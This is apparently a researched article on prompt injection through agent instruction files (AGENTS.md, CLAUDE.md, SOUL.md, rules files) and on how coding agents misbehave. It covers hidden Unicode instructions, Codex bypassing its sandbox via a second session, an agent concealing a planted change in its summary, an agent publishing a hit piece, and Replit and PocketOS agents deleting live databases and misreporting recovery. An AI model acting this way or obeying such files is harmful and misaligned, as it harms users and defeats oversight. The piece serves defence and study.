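Weizman and Samet then tested the attack in an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the program that the file specified in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers used the real package once and otherwise mostly used a harmless program that opens a calculator.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, which nobody has found on a customer's computer. In about half of the tests, Claude Code changed a project setting so that its requests went to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token. Anyone with that token can use the account. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers also ran their own code within the same session, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). One news report, *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), says code ran in "about half"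 of the tests, but the other accounts apply that figure to the changed setting or the leaked token.

These rates are not a fair comparison of the two products, because an attacker wrote one file, the researchers wrote the other, and the files contained different instructions. Claude Code also normally needs the user's approval to change that setting, and the model often refuses, so both the harness and the model may have contributed to the lower rate.

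About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions there. People do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. These customers are businesses, so a business with one such employee may count the same as one with hundreds. The 1,300 sessions are also hard to interpret without the total number of sessions. About a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, which may matter more in the long run. If an agent visits the web page, there may be nobody at the screen to see the download notification.

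Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick points out that its report is also advertising. Every figure comes from the company, so there is good reason for caution about how common the danger is. The main finding is easier to accept, because Codex is supposed to follow an AGENTS.md in its working folder. OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research. Both advise users to start agents in the project's own folder.

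### Authority from a name and a place

The 2,000 words became standing guidance because the file was named AGENTS.md. If they had arrived in the Downloads folder as `notes.txt`, Codex would have seen them only by opening the file, and then only as tool output. The harness checks the file's name, its location and whether the user trusts the folder, but not who wrote the file or how it arrived.

This shortcut is usually reasonable, because an outsider cannot normally put a file in a developer's project folder. Weizman and Samet argue that Downloads is the exception, "the one folder the web can write to on its own". That used to matter less because operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet, so a downloaded file could do little by itself. They have no such check for a text file, which does nothing until an agent reads it.

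The report's title still slightly overstates the problem. As Vaughan (2026) explains in a blog post on Codex, an AGENTS.md cannot run a command. The model has to decide to run it, and the harness's approval rules then apply. This distinction offered Codex users little protection because the compliance rate was above 90%, but an attack can still fail if the model doesn't run the command or the approval rules block it.

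Starting the agent in a project folder, as Anthropic advises, does not always keep a planted file out. A developer might unpack a project into a subfolder of Downloads and start Claude Code in that subfolder. KIberblick notes that Claude Code's search of the folders above would then reach an AGENTS.md in Downloads. Claude Code would load that file if it found no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md along the way, and it would load a planted CLAUDE.md whether or not it found those files. Codex is safer here because it does not search above the project root, and if it finds no root, it checks only the current folder.

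Attackers can also plant instructions in files without special names, such as READMEs. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions in a README led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. Developers often ask an agent to set up a project by following its README, which gives the file an authority that the harness did not. Checking the origin of every AGENTS.md would therefore not prevent these attacks.

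### Text that people cannot see

The customer could have opened the file in the Downloads folder and read it. In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security described an attack that even a careful reader would miss. It called the attack the "Rules File Backdoor", after the rules files that Cursor and GitHub Copilot load as instructions.

The Unicode character standard includes some invisible characters, which have ordinary uses such as joining the parts of an emoji or setting the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text. Editors usually don't display them, but a model receives them as part of its input. Pillar used these characters to hide instructions in a rules file that looked like normal coding advice. When a developer asked for a simple web page, the assistant added a script from an outside address and did not mention it in its reply.

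A person and a model can therefore read different text in the same file. If someone adds only invisible characters to an existing line, a diff marks the line as changed, but the old and new versions look the same, so a reviewer could easily mistake the edit for a change in spacing. The added script was visible in the finished page, so the developer could still have found it by reading the code.

Cursor and GitHub both replied that users are responsible for reviewing what the tools produce. In May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning is a better answer because a program can quickly find characters that a person can't see.

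### Text in a project the developer chose to trust

Other attackers put their files in projects that developers already want to use. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes malicious additions to mantine-datatable, an open-source project for displaying tables in web applications. Miasma is a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. One added file was a rule for Cursor that presented running a script as a normal setup step. Other changes made the same script run when a developer opened the folder in the editor VS Code or ran the project's tests.

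The Cursor rule needed a model to follow it, but the editor and test settings did not. According to the write-up, developers could safely clone the repo but not open it.

The planted rule was fully visible and resembled a good entry in an instruction file. Kubo's AGENTS.md also tells agents to use the project's own build command, for a sound reason. To tell a malicious rule from a legitimate one, a reader has to open the script it refers to and understand what it does.

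The attacker does not need a script either. Prompt Security showed that a harmless-looking AGENTS.md in a repository could lead an agent in VS Code to email internal data outside the organisation. The editor loaded the file automatically, so any contributor could have redirected the agents of everyone else on the project once a maintainer accepted their change.

Researchers at NVIDIA showed that a file can also change after the developers have reviewed it. Their example was a small program that printed "Hello, World!" and relied on a malicious package:

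1. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", and Codex started the task in a new isolated environment.
2. The package, which could run its own code there, overwrote AGENTS.md.
3. The new text directed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program instead of making the requested change.
4. It also directed Codex to leave the delay out of its commit messages and its summary of the pull request, according to daily.dev.

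The project's shared repository could have had a good AGENTS.md throughout. The example uses Go, but *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) lists ways that packages for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust can also run code while a developer installs them or builds the program.

OpenAI concluded that the risk was not much greater than that of any compromised package. This is partly right, because the attacker's code was already running in the environment and could have done damage without Codex. But the altered file also made the agent's summary of its work misleading, so a developer who relied on the summary instead of reading the diff would have missed the delay.

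| Case | What the attacker changed | What a person could see | Safeguard that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder | Added an AGENTS.md outside any project | The whole text, but nobody had opened it | Approval for a new instruction file |
| Rules File Backdoor | Hid text in a rules file | Only the harmless part | A warning about hidden characters |
| Miasma | Added agent and editor files to a public project | The instruction, but not what the script would do | A check of the script before opening the project |
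| NVIDIA's demonstration | Overwrote AGENTS.md during a task | Possibly a clean file in the shared repository | A check after the package had run |

### Prompts to trust a folder

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder the user trusts. But the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. If someone uses Codex to sort invoices in Downloads on Monday, an AGENTS.md that arrives there on Tuesday is trusted too. Check Point Research found a similar weakness in how Codex once handled a settings file. An attacker could replace an entry's contents after the user had approved it.

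A trust prompt is also of limited use when the user has a good reason to accept it. A developer who has cloned a project to fix a bug will probably say they trust it, often before reading any of its files. Some attacks avoid the prompt altogether. The Hacker News (2026) describes one in which a README recommended a supposed security checker. When the user asked the agent to test the project's security, the agent ran the program without any warning. An ordinary README does not trigger Claude Code's trust prompt the way settings files do.

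Forever Security concludes that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because the agents behaved as designed, though a better design may be possible. On Windows, a program that downloads a file can mark it as coming from the internet so that other programs handle it more carefully, as text/plain's *Downloads and the Mark-of-the-Web* explains. A harness could check for this mark and ask the user before loading a downloaded instruction file. It could also refuse to treat Downloads as a project. Neither change would have helped with Miasma, because files that arrive through Git normally don't have the mark.

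### Review and hash baselines

A maintainer who reviews instruction files the same way as code can reject a file like the one in Prompt Security's demonstration. The reviewer needs a tool that displays hidden characters and has to read long files to the end, since the harmful part of the 13 KB file came late. Short files are easier to review. Review doesn't protect a folder like Downloads, which has no Git history and no maintainer.

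A hash baseline can catch changes that bypass review. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. The team stores the hash of each approved instruction file, and a program calculates it again before a session starts. If even one invisible character has changed, the hashes will differ and the program can stop the session. In NVIDIA's example, the check would have to run after the package had changed the file, because an earlier check would read the original. The team also has to store the approved hashes where the package cannot change them.

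The comparison flags every change to a file, whether or not the change is dangerous. Developers edit many of these files often, and if they get a warning after every legitimate edit, they may start approving new hashes without reading the diff. A baseline also offers no protection if the first version was malicious, as it would be for someone who first cloned a project after an attacker had altered it. For the Downloads case, the harness would need a stricter rule: ignore any instruction file without an approved hash. That would stop the planted file but make every new project slower to start.

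### Scanning

The monitoring software in the Downloads case recognised the package, and the researchers found the instruction file only when they traced the installation attempt to its source. The campaign behind the package had gone unnoticed for about two years. During that time, a scanner that relied on a list of known malicious packages would have allowed the installation.

Scanning the instruction file itself is harder. A simple program can find hidden characters, although it will also flag some legitimate ones. It cannot easily detect a calm, professional request to install a tool. Forever Security's researchers, whom David quotes, consider that tone essential to the attack.

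Google Cloud recommends software that analyses what a file would lead an agent to do, instead of looking for known patterns, and sells such a service. This approach is better suited to these attacks, but the software doing the analysis must also read the attacker's text and could be manipulated by it. In the case The Hacker News describes, the agent ran the malicious program while checking the project for security problems. A model that scans instruction files should therefore be unable to run commands.

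### Limiting what a misled agent can do

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, so it can prevent harm even when the agent follows a planted instruction. In Forever Security's tests, Codex's sandbox blocked network access, but Codex then started a second session with the sandbox and approval prompts turned off and used it for the installation. Reports differ on where the idea came from. David writes that the planted file contained the instruction, while KIberblick quotes the company's description of the option as one "the model wrote itself". In either case, the sandbox failed because it let Codex start a program outside it.

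Approval prompts give the user a last chance to intervene, unless the harness is set to approve everything automatically. They work best when the request is clearly unrelated to the task. A user who has asked an agent to rename a few photographs has good reason to question a request to install a package, but the same request would be much less surprising during a software project.

KIberblick recommends creating an empty folder for quick jobs and never starting an agent in Downloads or the home folder. This takes almost no effort and would have kept the customer's agent away from the planted file, as long as the new folder was not inside Downloads. If an agent may already have followed such a file, deleting the file is not enough, because changed settings stay in place, as would any notes the agent had saved to its memory, and a stolen login token keeps working until the user replaces it.

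## Agents that write their own instructions and memory

Standing instructions can also change without an attacker, because some harnesses let the agent edit them. In February 2026, an agent that could edit its own instructions published a piece attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent's operator later released the file that defined its personality, but nobody has established who wrote some of the file's most combative lines.

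### The matplotlib incident

The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a harness that can give an agent access to a user's messages, files and calendar. As Willison (2026) recounts, it opened a pull request for a minor speed improvement that the project had labelled a good first task. Shambaugh closed the request, which was clearly AI-generated. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

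In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used GitHub records to reconstruct the agent's activity. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that no person was steering it at the time.

The operator then came forward anonymously. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's follow-up post, which quotes the operator's account. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said most of their own messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered,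 "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator had also told the agent to blog about its work, preferring to read the blog instead of receiving messages. The blog served as a progress file, except that the public could read each entry as soon as the operator could. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### Who wrote SOUL.md?

According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the harness loads SOUL.md in normal sessions, and the file should set the agent's tone, opinions and boundaries. MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md contained instructions for the agent to push back when it was right and not to let people or other AI systems intimidate it. The file also prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and permitted everything else. It contained no order to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training. Shambaugh was struck mainly by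 how ordinary the file was.

| Text in the agent's file | Evidence about its author |
|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The spelling mistake suggests a person |
| "Always support the USA 1st ammendment" | The spelling mistake suggests a person, but the operator did not know when the line appeared or changed |
| "Don't stand down" | The operator did not know when the line appeared or changed |
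| "Stop hedging with 'it depends.' Commit to a take." | Nearly the same words as a prompt in OpenClaw's guide |
| "This file is yours to evolve" | Identical to OpenClaw's template |

The free-speech line shows how weak this evidence is. Shambaugh cites the line's wording as a sign that the operator wrote it, but also cites the fact that the operator didn't know when the line appeared as a sign that the agent wrote it.

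The line about hedging may have a third source. A Japanese version of OpenClaw's guide includes a prompt that users can paste in to make the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. The prompt asks for strong opinions, in almost the same words as MJ Rathbun's file, and tells the agent to delete rules that sound corporate. If the operator used this prompt, the agent edited the file at the operator's request, with wording from OpenClaw's documentation. It is unclear whether the guide included the prompt in February.

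OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* now tells agents to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, and another copy of the template from OpenClaw advises asking first when in doubt. MJ Rathbun's file had neither line. This omission may matter as much as what the file contained, because an agent that followed either line would have had a reason to consult its operator before publishing. Without dates for the different templates, we can't tell whether someone removed the caution or it was never there.

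Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. If the agent acted on its own, Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some lines of SOUL.md and the agent added or changed others. The agent wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." It could know who wrote a line only if some file recorded it.

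OpenClaw's template lets the agent update SOUL.md as it learns "who you are", and asks it to tell the user about any change. The agent can also edit that request, since it is in the same file, and the template mentions no harness feature that would report a change if the agent did not. MJ Rathbun's file contained the same request, yet the operator could not say when two of its lines were added. Either the agent did not report adding them, the operator missed the reports, or the operator added the lines and forgot.

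Shambaugh publicly asked for a version history, which would have shown when each line appeared, but the operator released only the final text. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Unless a copy of the history survives elsewhere, nobody can check when the lines were added.

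### How Claude Code's automatic memory works

Claude Code keeps most self-written text in its memory files, apart from the project's instructions. Suppose a developer tells the agent on Monday to run tests against a real database instead of a simulated one. Based on Anthropic's documentation, the correction then passes through these steps:

1. The agent judges whether the correction will be useful in later sessions. It is supposed to skip anything it can work out from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers.
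2. It writes the correction to a separate file, such as `feedback_testing.md`, in the project's memory folder, and adds one line to the index, MEMORY.md. The developer sees a short message with the number of memories saved.
3. The harness records the time in the new file's header and measures the index. If the index is close to its size limit, the harness reminds the agent to shorten it and to merge or drop old entries.
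4. On Tuesday, the harness loads the index into the new session. The agent sees the one-line entry and opens the full note if it seems relevant.
5. The developer can use the memory command to open the folder and read, correct or delete the note.

The last step is optional, and the note may have influenced several sessions before anyone reads it. The harness deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the developer or the agent removes them, so a note can outlast the transcript of the session that produced it. Once the transcript is gone, the developer can see what the note says and when the agent last wrote it, but not what prompted it.

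Step 3 also leaves the agent to decide what to forget, and it may drop a useful warning to make room in the index.

### A new rule after every mistake

Many developers also ask the agent to write to the shared instruction file. rentierdigital.xyz's *claude md is the new env* recommends doing so after each mistake. In its example, the agent uses a server-only login package in browser code, and the developer asks it to fix the bug and then add a rule to CLAUDE.md to prevent a repeat. The author keeps these rules in a "Learned Rules" section, which is written entirely by the agent and includes a reminder to review it periodically. Anthropic instead suggests adding an entry when Claude makes the same mistake a second time.

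With this habit, the correction reaches every later session, and every colleague's agent if the team shares the file. The agent writes the rule while the details of the mistake are still in its context window, so the developer does not have to stop and document the mistake. People often leave such files untouched for months, and in experiments, agents that came across outdated lines did not repair them without being asked. A standing request to record corrections prompts the agent to update the file. Colleagues can also see the new rule in a diff, unlike a new memory.

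The drawback is that the rules pile up. *We cut CLAUDE.md to 33KB. Eighteen days later it was 45KB again* (rulestack, 2026) describes an agent that runs a small online shop and whose CLAUDE.md had reached 548 KB. On 18 August 2026, its developers cut the file to 33 KB by moving procedures, coding rules and background information into other files. They also added a check that would warn them at 45 KB. By 5 September, the file was eight bytes below that limit.

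Most of the growth was in two sections, the list of things the agent must not do and the steps it follows on each turn. Whenever the owner said "from now on" or "never do this without asking", the agent added a rule with its date, exceptions and related commands. Every addition was correct, and the agent deleted nothing because nothing had become wrong. The main text grew in size by almost half, but a team that counted only lines would hardly have noticed, because the agent packed more into each line. The number of lines rose only from 272 to 290, while the longest line went from 616 to 1,773 bytes.

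The agent stayed under the size limit by shortening the changelog at the end of the file, which recorded how the rules had changed. This was the wrong part to cut, and the rules themselves kept growing. According to rulestack, a test of the file's structure later stopped the growth, which the size limit had failed to do.

### Why rules are hard to delete

The same pattern appears in many other projects. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file accounted for 67% of deleted instructions. In 52 files that Chakrabarti tracked through a rewrite, growth was 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after.

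Chakrabarti found that new instructions were the most likely to be deleted, and that the chance of deletion fell with every commit. If instructions were deleted mainly because they had gone out of date, older ones should be the most likely to go. The proposed explanation is that maintainers forget why a rule exists and then are afraid to remove it. Two other findings support this, though neither proves it. Authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, and files that recorded reasons had 33% fewer rewrites. Only 0.9% of instructions came with a reason. Both people and agents edited these files, so the survey cannot show whether agents are worse than people at deleting instructions.

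Chakrabarti also ran an experiment in which agents did all the maintenance of a set of instructions. Each agent saw which results had failed, revised the instructions, and passed them to a fresh agent. After 51 rounds, the instructions were about three times as long as they needed to be. When agents could attach a comment to each instruction explaining the failure behind it, the instructions were only 1.4% longer than necessary. The model that carried out the tasks never saw these comments.

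Both versions satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the file short but did not make it more effective. A good set of instructions satisfied about 86%, so the agents had not learned most of what they needed, with or without the comments. Better models alone are unlikely to stop the file from growing. In a shorter test without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 left 68% more instructions than necessary and Claude Opus 5 left 572% more.

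An instruction file can be shortened without losing the reasons behind its rules. In *I cut my agent's instruction file by 62% and kept every rule* (2026), a developer describes a file that had grown because each incident added a rule, the story behind it and a worked example. The developer kept the constraints but moved many of the explanations and procedures to other files, cutting the main file from about 55 KB to 21 KB.

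### How a note becomes policy

An unnecessary rule mostly wastes space, but a false one can mislead every later session. Suppose an agent investigating a bug reads a GitHub comment from an outsider claiming that the project always skips a certain security check in one module. In that session, the comment is tool output and should carry little weight. But if the agent saves the claim as a project convention, the next session reads it as the agent's own memory, without the outsider's name. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The outsider doesn't need access to the memory file, because the agent makes the change. Recording where the claim came from would be a safeguard.

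*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes the problem as one of authority. Permission to store a text should not include permission to treat it as an instruction. The survey also found little evidence on how to repair the damage. By the time someone finds a false note, the agent may have copied its content into a plan, a rule or another note, and deleting the original leaves these copies in place.

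### Safety loss without an attacker

Stored experience can make an agent less safe even if every entry is harmless. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites this result from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of agents that browse the web or act in a simulated household. The agents first collected experience from ordinary tasks. When the agents then received harmful requests, the harness supplied the most relevant entries. With all seven models and on all three sets of tests, the agents carried out more of the harmful requests than before.

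On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the experience with additional system instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the longer input was not the cause. In the individual failures they examined, most of the entries involved described how to carry out an action or complete a task and gave no guidance on when to stop. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

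In an earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through real programming problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with its own strategies in the context window. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code, by the test's measure, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This effect is much larger than the one Zhao and colleagues found, but it was measured in only one model.

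Shao and colleagues also showed how an agent can learn the wrong lesson from success. They gave models a set of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then a new request. For over 60% of the new requests, leading models of the time chose what had previously earned good feedback, even though it harmed the user or the business. A customer-service agent, for example, might offer unrequested refunds because refunds had pleased earlier customers.

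The researchers tested something closer to a collection of strategies for getting tasks done. Claude Code's memory mainly stores preferences, corrections and project decisions, so these results do not transfer directly to it. All the models tested are also at least a year old.

### Poisoned practice tasks

Some research systems rewrite their own instructions or tools to improve their scores on a set of practice tasks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested whether an attacker who controlled only the practice tasks could make such an agent write unsafe code later. It used three systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents.

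The harmful lesson was to switch off the check that confirms a web server's identity. Without that check, an attacker can intercept the connection. The researchers then gave the changed agents ordinary tasks that did not require switching off the check.

| System and model | Poisoned runs | Unsafe solutions in each run | After further practice on clean tasks | After practice designed to undo the lesson |
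|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 30 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| SICA, Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Agents that practised only on clean tasks never wrote the unsafe code. The attack worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which had discouraged improvements specific to the practice tasks. Several other kinds of flaw were harder to teach. The researchers used small sets of tasks that all taught the same lesson, and they do not know whether a few bad tasks in a large collection would have the same effect.

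SICA and Hyperagents wrote the lesson into their own prompts as plain-language instructions, which makes them the closest parallel to an agent that adds rules to CLAUDE.md. The instructions remained after the bad tasks were gone because skipping the check never made an ordinary task fail. After practice on a general security test, 27 to 30 of 30 solutions were still unsafe. The one remedy that worked required knowing what the lesson had been, and only Hyperagents removed the instruction completely.

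Review by other models was unreliable. SICA submits each change to three model reviewers, and in the runs with Qwen all three endorsed switching off the check everywhere. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent flagged the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. The researchers later added a reviewer that could veto unsafe changes. It approved the first version on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tasks, then rejected the next one.

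### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on a false or planted rule | Effect on growth | Does it show who wrote a line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Can stop it before it takes effect | Small | Only if someone records the decision |
| Separate files for people and agents | Narrows down where to look | Small | Yes, as far as person or agent |
| Recorded origin | Makes it easier to recognise and trace | Makes deletion easier | Yes, line by line |
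| Expiry dates | Limits how long it lasts | Large | No |

Approval works best right after the incident, when the person still remembers what happened. A command described on alexop.dev searches a conversation for lessons, proposes where to save them in the project's documentation, and asks before writing anything. Asking first could keep out a false rule if the person recognizes that it is false. It would have done little to limit the growth of rulestack's file, because the owner had requested those rules and would presumably have approved each one.

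According to verl-omni's guide *Editing Agent Instructions*, contributors should test whether the agent already behaves correctly before adding a rule. For a one-off incident, they should prefer an automatic check to a new rule. If a file gets too long, they should split or prune it and avoid compressing its sentences the way rulestack's agent did.

Separate files make it clear which text a person has chosen. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes an agent framework in which the user edits SOUL.md and the agent records the user's preferences in USER.md. Text never moves between the two files, and changes to the agent's memory reach its standing prompt only in the next session, which gives the user some time to review them. OpenClaw also has a file named SOUL.md, but its agents may rewrite it. Separate files would have shown whether MJ Rathbun's operator or the agent itself wrote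 the line about free speech, provided the agent's permissions kept it from editing the operator's file. The agent's own text can still be harmful in a separate file, since the strategies that weakened refusals in the experiment by Shao and colleagues were also stored experience.

Git can record the origin of each line, and OpenClaw advises users who want their agent's personality to stay stable to keep SOUL.md under version control. An agent that commits under its user's name makes every line in the history appear to be the user's, so it needs to commit under its own name. Someone also has to keep a copy of the history on another machine, or the history will disappear if the agent's copy is lost, as may have happened with MJ Rathbun.

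To explain why a rule exists, a useful entry would record the mistake that led to the rule, along with a name and date, and whether the information came from the user, the code or an outside page. In CLAUDE.md, the comments that Claude Code strips before loading suit this purpose, because the agent still sees them if it opens the file to edit it. Chakrabarti's experiment used nearly the same arrangement, with comments that reached only the agents that maintained the instructions.

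Expiry dates suit temporary notes, such as a ban on new features until Friday's release, but are riskier for lasting rules. Chakrabarti argues that neither age nor disuse shows that an instruction is obsolete, and recommends involving a person in deletions and exempting safety rules from automatic removal. For most rules, then, the date should prompt a review by a person instead of a deletion. The unsafe instructions in Roesner and Kohno's experiments survived repeated rounds of clean practice, and a model reviewer had already approved one of them.

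## Written rules, settings files and enforced limits

An agent can break a rule even when the rule has a known author and a recorded reason. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on all changes.

### The Replit database deletion

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an application from plain-language requests. After days of unwanted changes, he declared a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). It is unclear whether any of these orders were also in an instruction file.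 A file would probably not have helped, because nothing in the harness would have enforced it either.

The agent ran database commands anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reports. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds.

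SaaStr later called the agent's direct access to live data the biggest problem. The preview and development versions of the application shared one database, though Lemkin's team had assumed that each had its own.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to its current documentation, Replit automatically connects the agent's sessions to the development database, so changes there do not directly modify live data. An agent that ignores a freeze can still wipe the development database, but the loss is mostly test data. The separation limits the damage without making the agent more likely to respect a freeze. The planning mode comes closer to what Lemkin had asked for.

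### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. The agent was working in a test environment when a login credential did not match.
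2. It looked for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to much more.
3. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database.

The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Crane writes that both Cursor's standing prompt and the project's own rules contained safety instructions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against guessing and another against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Neither rule mentions storage volumes, though the second was fairly clearly meant to prevent unrequested damage. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that limits belong in the token system and in the services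 agents call.

Railway's account supports that conclusion but disputes some details. Crane says that every Railway token has full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including ones for a single environment, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older interface that the agent called did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface and recovered the customer's data. The delay works whether or not the agent has read any rules, and it also protects against human mistakes.

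Prisma, which makes database software, combines a written rule with an enforced one. Its guide to AGENTS.md files tells agents never to reset a database without explicit confirmation from a person, except for a temporary one created for the current task. Since August 2025, Prisma's command-line tool has also detected several common agents and enforced a version of this rule. That protection covers only commands sent through the tool, so an agent with a database password could use a different program, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's dashboard.

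### Removing one passage

These accidents cannot show how much a written rule matters, because nobody knows how often the rules had worked before. Qu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) by removing one passage from otherwise identical requests. The tasks were harmless, and an agent could complete each one without exceeding its authority. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the credentials for the live system.

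The full version of each request included a "Scope of consent" passage, which set out what the agent was allowed to do. The researchers ran 76 tasks in Claude Code with and without this passage. They turned off the harness's approval checks, so only the model's judgment protected the files. A program then searched the logs and the remaining files for evidence of forbidden actions.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overstepped with the passage | Overstepped without it |
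|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

The study's headline figure, a rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, comes from a Chinese model running in Claude Code. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the agent sometimes overstepped even when the passage was included. The passage was also part of the request, so the experiment does not show what effect the same words would have in CLAUDE.md.

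The usual size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers selected the 76 tasks by hand. In a larger set of 500, they also varied the wording, the files and other features at random. GLM-4.6 overstepped only 2.6 percentage points more often in that set without a statement of scope than with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall rates may also be somewhat too high. When people rechecked a sample, they disagreed with the program on 6 of the 25 runs it had flagged, all in one category of task.

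The harness made a bigger difference than the passage. On the 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing. Asking did not visibly reduce task completion. Across the models tested, OpenHands completed 75% of tasks and Claude Code 70%.

### Does the agent ignore limits or not know them?

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that the agent matches its behaviour to a sentence about scope instead of inferring the limits from the task, and Qu and colleagues agree. This is plausible for `.env.old`, which a careful person would leave alone without being told. In other tasks, though, the sentence may supply information that the agent could not have worked out.

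In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one, a user asks the agent to delete outdated experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only that user's files, but the request does not include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so the agent could not have deduced the rule and would have had to ask.

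The researchers then stated the permitted environment, owner and part of the software in each request. In 384 new runs, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. This is a much stronger result than Qu and colleagues obtained, and a good reason to state limits clearly. It does not rule out overstepping, because if the runs were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.8% would be compatible with this result. These statements were also complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key, and a hurried developer's rules may not be.

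### Automatic approval

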